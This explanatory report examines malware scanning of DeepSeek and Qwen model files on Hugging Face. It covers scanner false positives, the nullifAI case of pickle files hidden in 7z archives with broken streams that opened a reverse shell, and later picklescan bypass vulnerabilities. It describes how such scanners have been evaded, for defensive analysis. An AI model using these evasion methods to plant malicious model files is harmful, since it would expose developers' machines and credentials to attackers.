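Protect AI's version lists for other official repositories give scan dates but no written verdicts. These repositories include *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-V3*; *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-OCR*, a model that reads text in images; *Qwen / Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*; and two of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* and *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*. The table ends with a similar list for Qwen3-0.6B, from another Protect AI entry.

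| Official repository | Scan of the release version | Latest dated scan | Versions never scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 27, 2024 | March 22, 2025 | 6 of 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | January 20, 2025 | November 21, 2025 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Never | March 22, 2025 | At least 6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Never | November 21, 2025 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not labelled | November 21, 2025 | At least 5 |
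| Qwen3-0.6B | Not labelled | November 21, 2025 | At least 6 |

Many of the skipped versions differ from adjacent versions only by a small edit, often to the README, so a scan of the next version covers the same weights. The missing scans of release versions matter a little more, because many people download a model as soon as it comes out. Guardian skipped the release version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B but scanned the next one on January 21, 2025, a day after R1 came out. Five of the seven repositories, counting Qwen3-8B, have scans dated November 21, 2025, which suggests that Palo Alto rescanned the latest versions of many models at once.

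The top line of the entries for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-0.6B reads "Never Scanned", which can mislead visitors who don't see the many scans listed below it. R1 itself does not seem to have a public entry, which would make the blog post Protect AI's only published result for that model.

The Hub's own labels are also incomplete for official files. On the page for DeepSeek-Prover-V1, an older model for mathematical proofs, the label "Safe" appeared next to .gitattributes, a small settings file, and an empty license file. But config.json and the first 8.59-gigabyte weights file had no label about a year after DeepSeek uploaded them.

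DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and previews of V4 in 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek V4*. No security company appears to have published a scan of the official files for either, and neither seems to have an entry in Insights DB. V3.2's behavior has been tested, though, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3.2*, a page in its model catalog, warns that the model is more likely than others to produce harmful content and scores lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

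## Why scanners flag community copies of DeepSeek and Qwen

Protect AI's January 2025 post on DeepSeek-R1 only briefly explained why Guardian had flagged some fine-tuned DeepSeek variants from other accounts. The company wrote that these models could run arbitrary code when loaded or had "suspicious architectural patterns".

Protect AI said there were "several" such models but did not name them, give a number, identify the files that had caused the warnings, or say whether any of those files contained malware. It promised further analysis but does not appear to have published it. The variants with suspicious architectures were probably ONNX conversions, since Guardian's architectural check seems to have covered only ONNX at the time. The variants that could run code on loading may have been harmless, because ordinary fine-tuning can produce such files. A flagged copy of Qwen is a likely example.

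### A flagged copy of Qwen2.5

Palo Alto Networks' Insights DB entry for the copy, *molla202 / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo*, records a scan on October 23, 2025, with the verdict "Suspicious". Guardian reported one problem, PAIT-PYTCH-101, described as "PyTorch Model Suspicious Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time". The entry lists no backdoor or runtime threats.

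Most of the long name describes where the model came from. Gensyn runs RL Swarm, a system in which people train models together on their own computers, and it reposted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as their starting point. Featherless' *Gensyn/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct* (2025), a page in a model-hosting company's catalog, describes that copy as unmodified. The user molla202 then fine-tuned Gensyn's copy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Featherless' *molla202/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-barky_invisible_hippo* (2025) dates the result to April 21, 2025. The three random words at the end probably identify the participant. Another Hugging Face account has a Qwen model and a DeepSeek-Coder model whose names both end in "graceful_slender_toucan".

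Guardian uses different warning codes for files it considers malicious and files it considers only suspicious. Protect AI's *PAIT PKL 101* explains the equivalent warning for plain pickle files, which means that the file contains a "suspicious operator" that will run on loading, but Guardian has not conclusively found it to be malicious. *PAIT PKL 100* covers the stronger finding and asks publishers to report how they corrected the problem. Publishers with a 101 warning can instead explain why their use of the operator is legitimate, so Protect AI expects some of these files to be harmless.

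### The file behind the warning

Palo Alto's entry does not name the file that triggered the warning. The file was almost certainly not a safetensors file, because the rule covers PyTorch files that run code when loaded. The most likely candidate is training_args.bin, a small pickle file where Hugging Face's training software saves a run's settings.

Other Qwen fine-tunes with flagged files support this. Hugging Face's *kguo2 / Qwen2.5-7B* has four safetensors files of weights, totalling 15.2 gigabytes, and the Hub labels them all "Safe". The only file labelled "Unsafe" is training_args.bin, which is 8.06 kilobytes. Hugging Face's *Ekanari / Qwen2.5-0.5B* has the same pattern, with "Safe" weights and an "Unsafe" training_args.bin of 5.37 kilobytes. So does Hugging Face's *sAviOr287 / testing_new*, another Qwen-based model.

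The Hub also lists each pickle file's imports, 15 for the kguo2 file and 11 for the Ekanari file. Nearly all come from PyTorch and Hugging Face's own libraries, such as the classes that record which optimizer the user chose and when to upload the model. Both lists also include getattr, the lookup function that many scanners treat as dangerous. *NeoCodes-dev / Qwen2-0.5B-GRPO-test* is a Qwen model also trained with GRPO, but its training_args.bin does not import getattr and has no "Unsafe" label.

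An old version of Python probably explains the difference. Several training settings are enums, Python's type for a choice from a fixed list, such as whether to save the model after every pass through the data or every 500 steps. For a time, Python 3.11 saved enums by name, so loading the pickle file required getattr to find the chosen option. Furman (2023), in *[3.11] gh-105332*, switched Python back to saving the option's value, which does not require getattr. Two people could fine-tune the same Qwen model with the same settings and get different labels if one had not updated Python since June 2023.

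This does not prove that training_args.bin triggered the warning on molla202's copy. The "Unsafe" labels on the similar repositories may come from picklescan, while the warning on molla202's copy came from Guardian, which may not treat getattr the same way. The repository could also contain another pickle file that triggered the warning. But if the explanation is right, the flagged code only restores a training setting, and loading the model normally does not open the file.

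People who follow Hugging Face's own instructions can still end up with a flagged model. In the forum thread *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a beginner describes completing a tutorial from the Transformers documentation, uploading the resulting model, and finding that its training_args.bin file had been flagged.

### How many copies have the warning

Neither Protect AI nor Palo Alto appears to have published a count of Gensyn-Swarm copies with this warning. Searching Insights DB would not give a reliable count because its coverage is uneven. Protect AI's *ngunq / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-pale_whistling_coyote* lists eight versions of one copy, all scanned between April 5 and 7, 2025, but gives no verdict for any of them. Most of the versions listed in Protect AI's *drtestnet / Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-Gensyn-Swarm-stalking_bold_magpie* were never scanned.

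Protect AI published the best available totals, which cover the whole Hub. By April 1, 2025, Guardian had flagged 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned.

Guardian reported 352,000 issues in those models, an average of almost seven per flagged model. Protect AI does not say how it counts an issue that persists from one version to the next. If it counts the issue again each time, a single leftover file could account for many issues. The Ekanari repository, for example, had 45 commits because the training software repeatedly uploaded the model during training.

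Protect AI and Palo Alto do not seem to have published newer totals. The Hub has grown a great deal since then, and the 1.41 million repositories in the 2025 total are equal to only 43% of the 3.27 million that Düzgün counted in 2026. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones every day. If Guardian flagged 3.7% of them, about 5,600 Qwen copies would be flagged. The true number could be much higher or lower, since the rate comes from all kinds of models and is more than a year old.

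### JFrog's finding that most flags are false

JFrog examined the models on the Hub that scanners had marked "unsafe" because of their pickle files, and reported in March 2025 that more than 96% were harmless. It blamed many of these false positives on scanners that flag getattr without checking what the file uses it for.

Its main example is a pickle file in a test repository called ScanMe. According to its filename, the model is benign and any detection is a false positive. An attacker could choose the same name, so JFrog checked the code. The warning came from a single getattr call on line 8,627 of the decompiled file, where YOLO harmlessly looks up its own "forward" method, the standard function for running a model.

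JFrog wrote that the relevant scanners on the Hub had flagged this file, but it is unclear whether Guardian was one of them. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* lists five findings from a November 2024 scan, four of them "Unsafe", but doesn't identify the files. The repository holds several test files, so the findings may be about other files.

JFrog's *PyTorch model using getattr maliciously* explains how the company's scanner decides whether a getattr call is safe. The scanner checks which object the call reads from and which attribute it retrieves, and considers the call safe only if it couldn't lead to running arbitrary code. Looking up a training option in a fixed list should pass this test, so the scanner would probably clear the Qwen files that import getattr only to restore their settings.

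The 96% figure has weaknesses. JFrog did not publish how many models it examined, which ones, or its exact criteria for calling a file harmless. It judged the files with its own methods and announced the result along with its new scanner. Still, other researchers have found the same problem with getattr. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* tested several scanners and found that one wrongly flagged 16 of 252 harmless files because it forbids getattr.

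### The threats JFrog says other scanners missed

JFrog also gave two examples of threats that it says other scanners missed. The first was a model called transfo-xl, which the Hub marked as safe. Its pickle file used a function from the Transformers library to download and load a second, malicious model, but contained no harmful code itself. The scanners checked the names of imported functions, and this one did not look dangerous. JFrog says its own scanner detects the import and that its download-blocking product would also have stopped the second model.

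The other example, vgg16_light, was a Keras model with code in a Lambda layer. The code opened the Windows calculator, a common way for security researchers to prove that they can run a program on someone's computer. The Hub labeled the model "suspicious", which JFrog argued was too weak. More than 28,000 models had the same label at the time, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, so users had learned to ignore it.

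It is debatable whether vgg16_light counts as a missed threat, since the Hub warned people about it. JFrog's reason for calling the model dangerous also resembles Protect AI's position. The model's command opens a calculator, which does no damage, but JFrog objected that an attacker could easily replace it with a harmful command. An attacker could do the same with any Lambda layer, including the harmless ones that JFrog says scanners should not flag.

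JFrog criticizes false positives, but its own scanner has produced them. When Digregorio and colleagues tested it in 2025 on Keras models with harmless Lambda layers, it marked the models "Unsafe". Guardian gave the same models a milder warning.

### What should count as unsafe

Protect AI and JFrog disagree about whether a warning should mean that a file can run code or that its code does something harmful.

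How many files a scanner should flag depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), which predates either company's scanner on the Hub, examined 13,466 model files saved with methods that can run code. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 5,137 of them (38%), mainly because it covered pickle but not the other methods. That was far too few by the study's standard, which is close to Guardian's, yet a few months later the Hub was flagging far too many files by JFrog's standard.

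The best argument for Guardian's approach is that attackers can hide what their code does. Protect AI describes payloads concealed by compression or encoding, and attacks that combine several steps that each look harmless. Some attacks use functions in libraries the victim has already installed, so very little of the harmful code is in the file. A scanner that raises an alarm only after determining what the code does can miss any of these attacks. The owner of the transfo-xl model could also have evaded detection by pointing it to a second, harmless model and changing that model's contents after the scan.

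Protect AI also reports that Guardian warned users about models affected by CVE-2025-1550, a serious flaw in Keras, before the flaw became public. Guardian accepts only standard or verified Keras components and flags everything else, so it could detect these models without a description of how an attack would work.

JFrog's best argument is that people start ignoring warnings that are nearly always wrong. A user who has seen "Unsafe" on dozens of harmless Qwen fine-tunes may well click past it on a malicious one. False alarms also give companies a reason to turn off automatic blocking, which would otherwise stop real attacks.

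The drawback of JFrog's approach is that a scanner can misjudge code and clear a malicious file. No independent test seems to have measured how often JFrog's scanner does this. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that ModelShield, a research tool that monitors what a model does when it runs, raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. These results give some idea of the tradeoff between false alarms and missed files, but ModelShield works differently from JFrog's scanner, so JFrog's results could be much better or worse.

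Experts can also disagree about whether a file is malicious. PickleBall's collection of malicious models included a file from a popular tweet sentiment model. Qin and colleagues inspected the file by hand, ran it in an isolated environment, and concluded that it was harmless.

A scanner that uses an allowlist of imports doesn't have to judge intent. The security firm Trail of Bits added an allowlist to Fickling, its open-source tool for analyzing pickle files. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in the company's test and passed 99% of the safe ones. But in the ModelShield comparison, Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive format and flagged all 252 harmless files. The results differ so much that the two groups probably ran different versions or modes of the tool.

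Each vendor benefits from the definition it prefers. Guardian's broad rule produces large totals, which help Palo Alto sell a product that blocks risky models. The page for molla202's Qwen copy advertises that product. Protect AI already had a scanner on the Hub when JFrog entered the market, so JFrog had an obvious reason to describe existing warnings as noise. JFrog promises "full transparency" about its verdicts, but users need another JFrog product, Catalog, to see the decompiled code behind them.

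The Hub shows the most severe verdict from its scanners, so a file that JFrog clears is still labeled "Unsafe" if another scanner flags it as unsafe.

### What a flag means for 100 files

If JFrog's rate is right, at least 96 of every 100 files that pickle scanning marks "unsafe" are harmless. This assumes one flagged file per model, because JFrog counted models. The risk is still serious, because if the other four files are malicious, someone who loaded ten flagged files at random would have about a one-in-three chance of running at least one malicious file.

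JFrog also claims in its post that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives". This is the share of false alarms the scanner removes, which is separate from the 96% of flagged files that are false alarms. If 100 files were flagged, of which 96 were false alarms and four were malicious, removing 96% of the false alarms would leave about four, so about half of the remaining warnings would be correct.

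Because malicious files are rare, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pickle files are malicious, and a scanner catches all of them but also flags 2.4% of the harmless files. It would raise about 240 false alarms and 10 correct ones, so 96% of its warnings would be false. The table shows the results for the same scanner with different numbers of malicious files.

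| Malicious files in 10,000 | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false | Malicious files per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 99.6% | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 240 | 96% | 4 |
| 100 | 238 | 70% | 30 |

JFrog's figure of 96% false alarms may not apply to DeepSeek and Qwen copies, since nobody has published an estimate of how many of them are malicious. Attackers like to use well-known names, which could make malicious files more common among these copies than on the Hub as a whole. But Qwen also has very many hobbyist fine-tunes, and if many of them include a training_args.bin that imports getattr, the share of false alarms could exceed 96%.

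JFrog's sample also covered all kinds of models with flagged pickle files, including image-recognition models that store their weights in pickle. A typical Qwen fine-tune keeps its weights in safetensors, so a warning about one is more likely to concern a leftover file. The rate covers only "unsafe" results from pickle scanning, so it does not apply to Guardian's "Suspicious" verdict on molla202's copy or Guardian's total of 51,700 flagged models.

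JFrog published its figure in March 2025, and the companies have updated their scanners since, so the figure may be out of date. As people move to newer versions of Python, fewer training_args.bin files should import getattr, which would remove one source of false alarms and make the remaining warnings more meaningful.

The flagged file is a better guide to whether a particular copy can be trusted than an average rate. If the only warning is on training_args.bin, and its imports are getattr and the usual training settings, the copy is probably harmless, and someone who only wants to run the model can skip downloading that file. A warning on a pickle file that holds the weights is more serious because the user has to load that file to run the model. If it imports something that can run operating system commands, that is a strong reason not to load it. JFrog's rate covers only files that a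 scanner flagged, so it doesn't show how many malicious files the scanners missed.

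## The nullifAI files that picklescan did not flag

On January 20, 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two malicious repositories that the Hub had not labelled "unsafe". Their pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. ReversingLabs (2025) made the case public in a statement on February 6 and named the evasion technique nullifAI.

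The files had nothing to do with DeepSeek or Qwen, although DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that ReversingLabs sent its report. One repository was glockr1/ballr7, the other had a long string of zeros for a name, and neither imitated a known model. ReversingLabs thought the files looked like a proof of concept, uploaded to test a new method of attack. The case matters for copies of DeepSeek and Qwen because picklescan had the same weaknesses with any pickle file it scanned.

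According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*, the payload checked whether it was running on Windows, Linux or a system such as macOS, then opened the reverse shell using a method suited to that system. The uploader had written the attacker's address into the file. Help Net Security used screenshots of the repositories to estimate that they had been online for more than eight months, which would date them to about May 2024 or earlier.

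ReversingLabs' own scanner, Spectra Assure, had flagged the files because their pickle data could execute code, start new processes and open network connections. Its rules, like Guardian's, cover what a file is able to do. The company acknowledges that code with these capabilities is not always malicious, but in this case its researchers read the flagged code and found the reverse shell.

### An archive that PyTorch could not open

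A PyTorch model file is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. The uploader of these models used the 7z compression format instead. Picklescan did not support 7z at the time, and ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why the Hub did not flag the models.

ReversingLabs' screenshot of the Hub's scan results supports that explanation. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the screenshot shows that picklescan apparently did not recognize the file as a pickle. If so, picklescan never reached the malicious code.

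The screenshot also shows that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, and ClamAV found no problem. ClamAV's result is unsurprising, because it did little to detect pickle exploits until Cisco updated it later in 2025. Guardian's result is harder to explain, because Protect AI advertised that Guardian could look inside compressed archives. It may not have been able to unpack 7z, or it may have unpacked the file and then failed on the damaged pickle inside. Neither ReversingLabs nor heise online gives a reason.

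Using 7z also made the attack much less likely to work. PyTorch's standard loading function, torch.load(), cannot open a 7z archive, so it would have failed before reaching the first pickle instruction.

### A pickle stream that breaks after the payload

When ReversingLabs unpacked the archives, it found a second unusual feature. The payload was at the start of each pickle file, and the file's list of instructions, or stream, became invalid shortly after the payload.

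Python's loader executes each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it. The table shows a simplified stream with the same fault, and what the loader and the old version of picklescan would do at each step.

| Step | Instruction | Python's loader | Picklescan before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import a function that can run code | Fetches the function | Reads the instruction without checking the function yet |
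| 2 | Put the payload on the stack | Stores it | Keeps reading |
| 3 | Call the function | Runs the payload | Keeps reading |
| 4 | An invalid instruction | Stops with an error | Stops with an error |
| 5 | Stop | Never reaches it | Never reaches it |

Both programs fail at step 4, but by then the loader has already opened the reverse shell, and the error does not close it. According to ReversingLabs, picklescan first checked that the whole file was valid and only then looked for dangerous functions. The error at step 4 ended the validity check, so picklescan never looked for dangerous functions.

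Checking the whole file first protects the user when the same program also loads the file. Hugging Face's safetensors loader, for example, rejects a malformed file before it returns any weights. Picklescan doesn't control loading, so when it stopped scanning a broken file, anyone could still download that file and open it with a program that made no such check.

Anyone who loaded a broken file would see an error message and get no working model. Many people would probably assume the download had gone wrong, and some might retry, which would run the payload again.

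### ReversingLabs' one-byte test

ReversingLabs made two pickle files to test whether a broken stream alone could hide a payload from picklescan. Both contained code that created a text file, a harmless stand-in for a reverse shell. The first was a valid pickle file, and the second was the same file broken by adding a single byte near the end, after the code.

| | Valid file | File with one extra byte |
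|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | Warned about a dangerous function | Reported an error, with no warning about the function |
| Python's loader | Created the text file and finished normally | Created the text file, then stopped with an error |

The two files differed only in that byte, so it must have caused the difference in picklescan's results. Picklescan recognized the function in the valid file, so a gap in its list of dangerous functions could not have been the cause. ReversingLabs separately mentions that another security company, Checkmarx, had found dangerous functions missing from the list.

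Picklescan did not report the broken file as clean. Its documentation on PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three possible scan results: no malware found, malware found, or scan failed. But a website or script that reacts only when malware is found will treat a failed scan much like a clean one. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) states that scanners like those on Hugging Face do not alert users to a malicious pickle file if the scanner hits an error.

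ReversingLabs ran this test on its own samples, not on the Hub. It proves that a broken stream could get past picklescan, but not that the two real models went undetected for this reason. If picklescan did not recognize the 7z archives as pickle files, it would have missed the payload even if the stream inside had been valid.

The company's two accounts differ on why the label was missing. In its research post, the company gives 7z as the likely reason and describes the handling of broken files as another shortcoming in picklescan. In its press statement, it says the attackers used corrupt pickle files to evade detection. The research post's explanation is more reliable because it fits the screenshot.

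It is also unclear whether the uploader broke the streams on purpose, since editing a pickle file by hand can easily damage it. Both models had the same fault, which makes an accident less likely, although the uploader could have made both with the same faulty script.

### Hugging Face's fix

Hugging Face removed both models less than 24 hours after ReversingLabs reported them. It also changed picklescan to identify threats in broken pickle files. ReversingLabs does not say which version contained the change, but it was probably version 0.0.19, which piwheels' *picklescan*, a package listing, shows was released on January 29. That was the only release between the report to Hugging Face and the public announcement.

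Picklescan added support for 7z slightly later. The change notes in Safety CLI's *Picklescan* list it under version 0.0.20, which piwheels dates to February 12, six days after ReversingLabs publicly disclosed the gap. Hugging Face may have been running the new code on the Hub before releasing it publicly.

The first fix follows the principle that a scanner should keep what it has found when it hits an error. In the example above, the scanner would report the dangerous import at step 1 even though it could not read step 4.

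This works well for pickle because the format is simple. As Applegate and Kellas explain, a pickle program runs its instructions in order and has none for jumping to another part of the file. If the loader will fail at step 4, it can only carry out steps 1 to 3, so a scanner that has read those three steps has read every instruction that could do harm.

That reasoning depends on the scanner and the loader failing at the same place. Picklescan reads files with pickletools, a Python module for analyzing pickle files, while Python loads them with separate code. Applegate and Kellas note that pickle has no official specification, so nothing guarantees that the two programs will handle every file the same way. If picklescan stopped at an instruction that the loader accepts, the loader would continue and could run a payload that picklescan had never read. Picklescan would then have no earlier finding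 to keep.

If a file stopped the scanner with an error but the loader could still read it, that would be a parser mismatch. To guard against this, the Hub also has to treat any unfinished scan as a reason for caution, even if the scanner found nothing before the error. The two real files did not need such a mismatch, because their streams were broken for the loader too. Researchers found several mismatches in picklescan after Hugging Face had fixed the nullifAI fault.

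Hugging Face could avoid all of these problems by banning pickle files. According to ReversingLabs, the company said it could ban them, do nothing, or allow them and try to make them safer. It chose the third option. A ban would have removed many legitimate models, but allowing pickle files means Hugging Face has to keep repairing its scanner as people find new ways around it.

ReversingLabs advises publishers to store any code needed to load a model separately from the saved model. DeepSeek had done this with R1, so a broken pickle stream could not hide a payload in the official weights, though it could in a community copy that contained a pickle file.

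### The risk to an ordinary user

The two models probably posed little danger to anyone who used PyTorch normally. Because torch.load() could not open them, a victim would have had to unpack the archive with another program and then load the pickle file inside it directly. Few people would do that for a model with no description or reputation, and a security researcher would be more likely to do it than a hobbyist.

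The names would not have attracted many downloads either, because someone searching the Hub for a DeepSeek or Qwen model had no reason to choose a repository named with a row of zeros. The streams broke before the loader could return a model, so nobody could have got either model to work and recommended it. ReversingLabs reports no victims and gives no download figures.

Loading the pickle file could have given the attacker a reverse shell with the same access as the program that loaded it. On a developer's computer, that might include source code, passwords and access keys. The attack would also have needed a machine waiting for the connection, and ReversingLabs does not say whether one was running.

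The reverse shell is the main reason to doubt that the uploader was harmless. Tomislav Pericin, a co-founder of ReversingLabs, said that the files "appear to be 'proof of concept' rather than active threats". Help Net Security noted that the name ballr7 resembles those of malicious models JFrog had found earlier, and that there were signs that researchers were behind such uploads. But it also reported JFrog's view that researchers usually demonstrate a flaw without causing damage, which makes a reverse shell a poor choice. An attacker testing a method before using it would also upload something that looked like a proof of concept.

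The payload can run on several operating systems. The uploader may have wanted real victims with different kinds of computer, or may have copied existing code, since ReversingLabs describes the payload as a typical reverse shell.

The broken stream was the more dangerous of the two features, though it probably did not help hide these files on the Hub. Using 7z hid the payload but also made the model impossible to load normally. A broken stream does not stop the attack, because the payload runs before the error. If someone had used one in a file that PyTorch could open, under the name of a popular model, ordinary users could have run the payload while picklescan reported only an error. PyTorch's restricted loading setting would have protected many users who had turned it on.

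### How two models became a "campaign"

Later articles describe nullifAI as far larger. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware*, published on May 8, 2026, reports that Hugging Face contained hundreds of malicious models. It says JFrog had found more than 100 models that could run code, and in the next sentence describes "the attack technique" as nullifAI. A reader would naturally conclude that the models JFrog found used nullifAI.

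ReversingLabs' evidence does not support this. The company identified two repositories and listed two file hashes for each. The four hashes may belong to four separate malicious files, or to two archives and the two pickle files inside them. Help Net Security noticed a similar name that may link ballr7 to JFrog's earlier finds, but a shared uploader would not mean that the earlier models used 7z archives or broken streams, which most malicious pickle files do not need.

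The Next Web also covers ClawHub, a website where people share add-ons, called skills, for the AI agent OpenClaw. Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills there and traced 335 of them to a single operation, which it called ClawHavoc. The article treats this as separate from nullifAI.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Two Pickle Attacks on Hugging Face in 10 Days* (2026), which cites The Next Web, conflates nullifAI with the 341 skills and describes it as a coordinated attack on both Hugging Face and ClawHub. It lists credential theft and cryptocurrency mining as the payloads, but the two models that ReversingLabs found opened a reverse shell. It also dates the attack to May 8, 2026, the day The Next Web published its story.

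Part of the confusion may come from the name. ReversingLabs used "nullifAI" for a technique, heise online then used it for the malware itself, and by 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions was using it for a campaign. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *nullifAI* entry keeps to the original facts: two malicious pickles, which Hugging Face removed within 24 hours, and an improvement to picklescan.

Because of the mistaken date, Tech Jacks Solutions gave poor advice. It told companies to immediately check which models they had downloaded around May 8, 2026, and to watch for an official response from Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had removed the two models more than 15 months earlier, and picklescan had been able to read 7z files since February 2025.

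## Later picklescan faults and tests of scanner coverage

After the nullifAI case, Hugging Face changed picklescan so that it reports dangerous functions even in a broken pickle file. Researchers have since found dozens of other ways to bypass the scanner. JFrog reported three of them on June 29, 2025. PyTorch could not open the nullifAI archives, but a model that used any of these three bypasses could load normally, which made them more useful to an attacker.

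### JFrog's three findings

CVE-2025-10155 arose because picklescan relied on file extensions. It tried to scan every file with a usual PyTorch extension, .pt or .bin, as a PyTorch model. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), this scan failed if the file was actually a plain pickle. JFrog's *XRAY-720936* (2025) adds that picklescan then returned an error without falling back to its ordinary pickle scan. PyTorch would still load the file because it identifies files by their contents.

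CVE-2025-10156 involved the checksums that a ZIP archive stores for its files. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, which programs use to detect damage. Picklescan opened archives with Python's standard ZIP module, which stops with an error if a checksum is wrong. PyTorch's developers disable this check, so PyTorch would load an archive that picklescan had failed to scan.

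CVE-2025-10157 was a fault in how picklescan used its blocklist. The blocklist included the Python module asyncio, which can start other programs, but picklescan matched only exact names, so the entry did not cover asyncio's submodules (the smaller modules inside it). Picklescan therefore rated imports of those submodules "Suspicious" instead of "Dangerous". The summary in stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, a list of the tool's known vulnerabilities, describes a file with such an import as "incorrectly considered safe", which overstates the fault. The lower rating was still a problem, because so many harmless models receive it that users tend to ignore it.

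JFrog gave each of the three flaws a "critical" score of 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do, and JFrog does not report that anyone had exploited the flaws. PyTorch's restricted loading setting should also have blocked the payloads unless the user or another program had turned it off.

According to JFrog, picklescan's maintainers fixed all three flaws on September 2, 2025, in version 0.0.31. Snyk's *picklescan vulnerabilities* dates that release to September 8, so September 2 may be when the maintainers changed the code. JFrog published its full account on December 2 and called the flaws "zero-day", which usually means no fix exists yet, although the fixed version had been available for almost three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains*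 repeated the term.

JFrog demonstrated the flaws only on picklescan. It does not say how Guardian or JFrog's own scanner would have rated the same files on the Hub, so another scanner might have warned users about them.

### The same kinds of fault in other versions

Sonatype, a company that checks open-source software for security problems, had already found four flaws in picklescan in early 2025. One, described in GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-1716* (2025), was that the blocklist did not include Python's package installer, so a model file could make the victim's computer install a malicious package. Another was that picklescan skipped any file without a standard pickle extension, whatever it contained (GitLab, 2025). The other two involved ZIP archives with altered headers, which made picklescan crash or overlook a file that PyTorch would still load.

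The table groups these flaws with JFrog's and some later ones, using the version numbers that stack.watch gives for the fixes.

| Kind of fault | Fixed by March 2025 | Fixed later in 2025 | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the file's name | CVE-2025-1889 (0.0.22) | CVE-2025-10155 (0.0.31) | None listed |
| Reading a ZIP archive differently from PyTorch | CVE-2025-1944 and CVE-2025-1945 (0.0.23) | CVE-2025-10156 (0.0.31) | None listed |
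| Reading pickle instructions differently from the loader | None listed | CVE-2025-71325 (0.0.27) | CVE-2026-53875 (1.0.3) |
| Missing or inexact blocklist entry | CVE-2025-1716 (0.0.21) | CVE-2025-10157 (0.0.31) | CVE-2026-3490 (1.0.4) |

Each of JFrog's findings was the same kind of fault as one the maintainers had fixed a few months earlier. They had fixed only the reported file extension, archive header or missing function, which left similar cases open.

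The faults in the first three rows are parser mismatches. Picklescan opens files with its own code, which must identify the file type, unpack the file and interpret every instruction the same way PyTorch does. An attacker needs only one difference between the two. Applegate and Kellas search for such differences with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, and compare how different Python implementations of pickle handle them.

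GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) describes a mismatch in how picklescan and PyTorch recognize files in PyTorch's older format, which start with an identifying number. Picklescan looked for that number written out in the file, while PyTorch ran the pickle instructions and accepted whatever number they produced. PyTorch could therefore recognize a file that picklescan did not.

stack.watch counts 15 picklescan vulnerabilities in 2026, up from seven in 2025. This looks like a sudden decline in the tool's quality, but all 15 entries are dated June 17 to 21, and picklescan had fixed every one of the flaws by March 2. Nine of them affect only versions older than 0.0.33, which came out in December 2025. Much of the increase is therefore late paperwork.

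The worst of the 15, CVE-2026-3490, has the maximum score of 10. Picklescan did not block a standard Python function that looks up other functions by name, so a malicious file could import it and use it to reach anything on the blocklist. Version 1.0.4 blocks this function. GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) reports that the previous version also failed to block at least seven modules in Python's standard library that can run commands or code. Picklescan reported zero issues for files that used these modules.

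Some of these entries misleadingly suggest that using picklescan is itself dangerous. One on stack.watch says that an attacker's code can run "when files are processed by PickleScan", but picklescan reads instructions without executing them. The danger comes when someone trusts the result and loads the file. The severity scores are also only approximate. For CVE-2026-53874, in which picklescan missed a code-running function nested inside another object, stack.watch gives 9.8 and OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) gives 9.3.

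In September 2026, the latest version of picklescan was 1.0.5, released on July 1. Snyk counted 63 vulnerabilities over the tool's history, none of them in 1.0.5. That is only mildly reassuring, because Snyk also listed none for version 1.0.0 when that version was new in January, but listed six by September, five of them high severity. Its count for version 0.0.32 rose from eight to 20 over the same period.

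### How much the scanners covered in 2025

Lists of reported vulnerabilities don't show how much a scanner covers. In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (August 2025), Liu, Meng and colleagues tried to measure coverage directly by testing four scanners. Two were picklescan 0.0.26 and the version of picklescan that Hugging Face runs on the Hub. The other two were from Protect AI: ModelScan 0.8.5, which is free and open-source, and the company's online scanner on the Hub.

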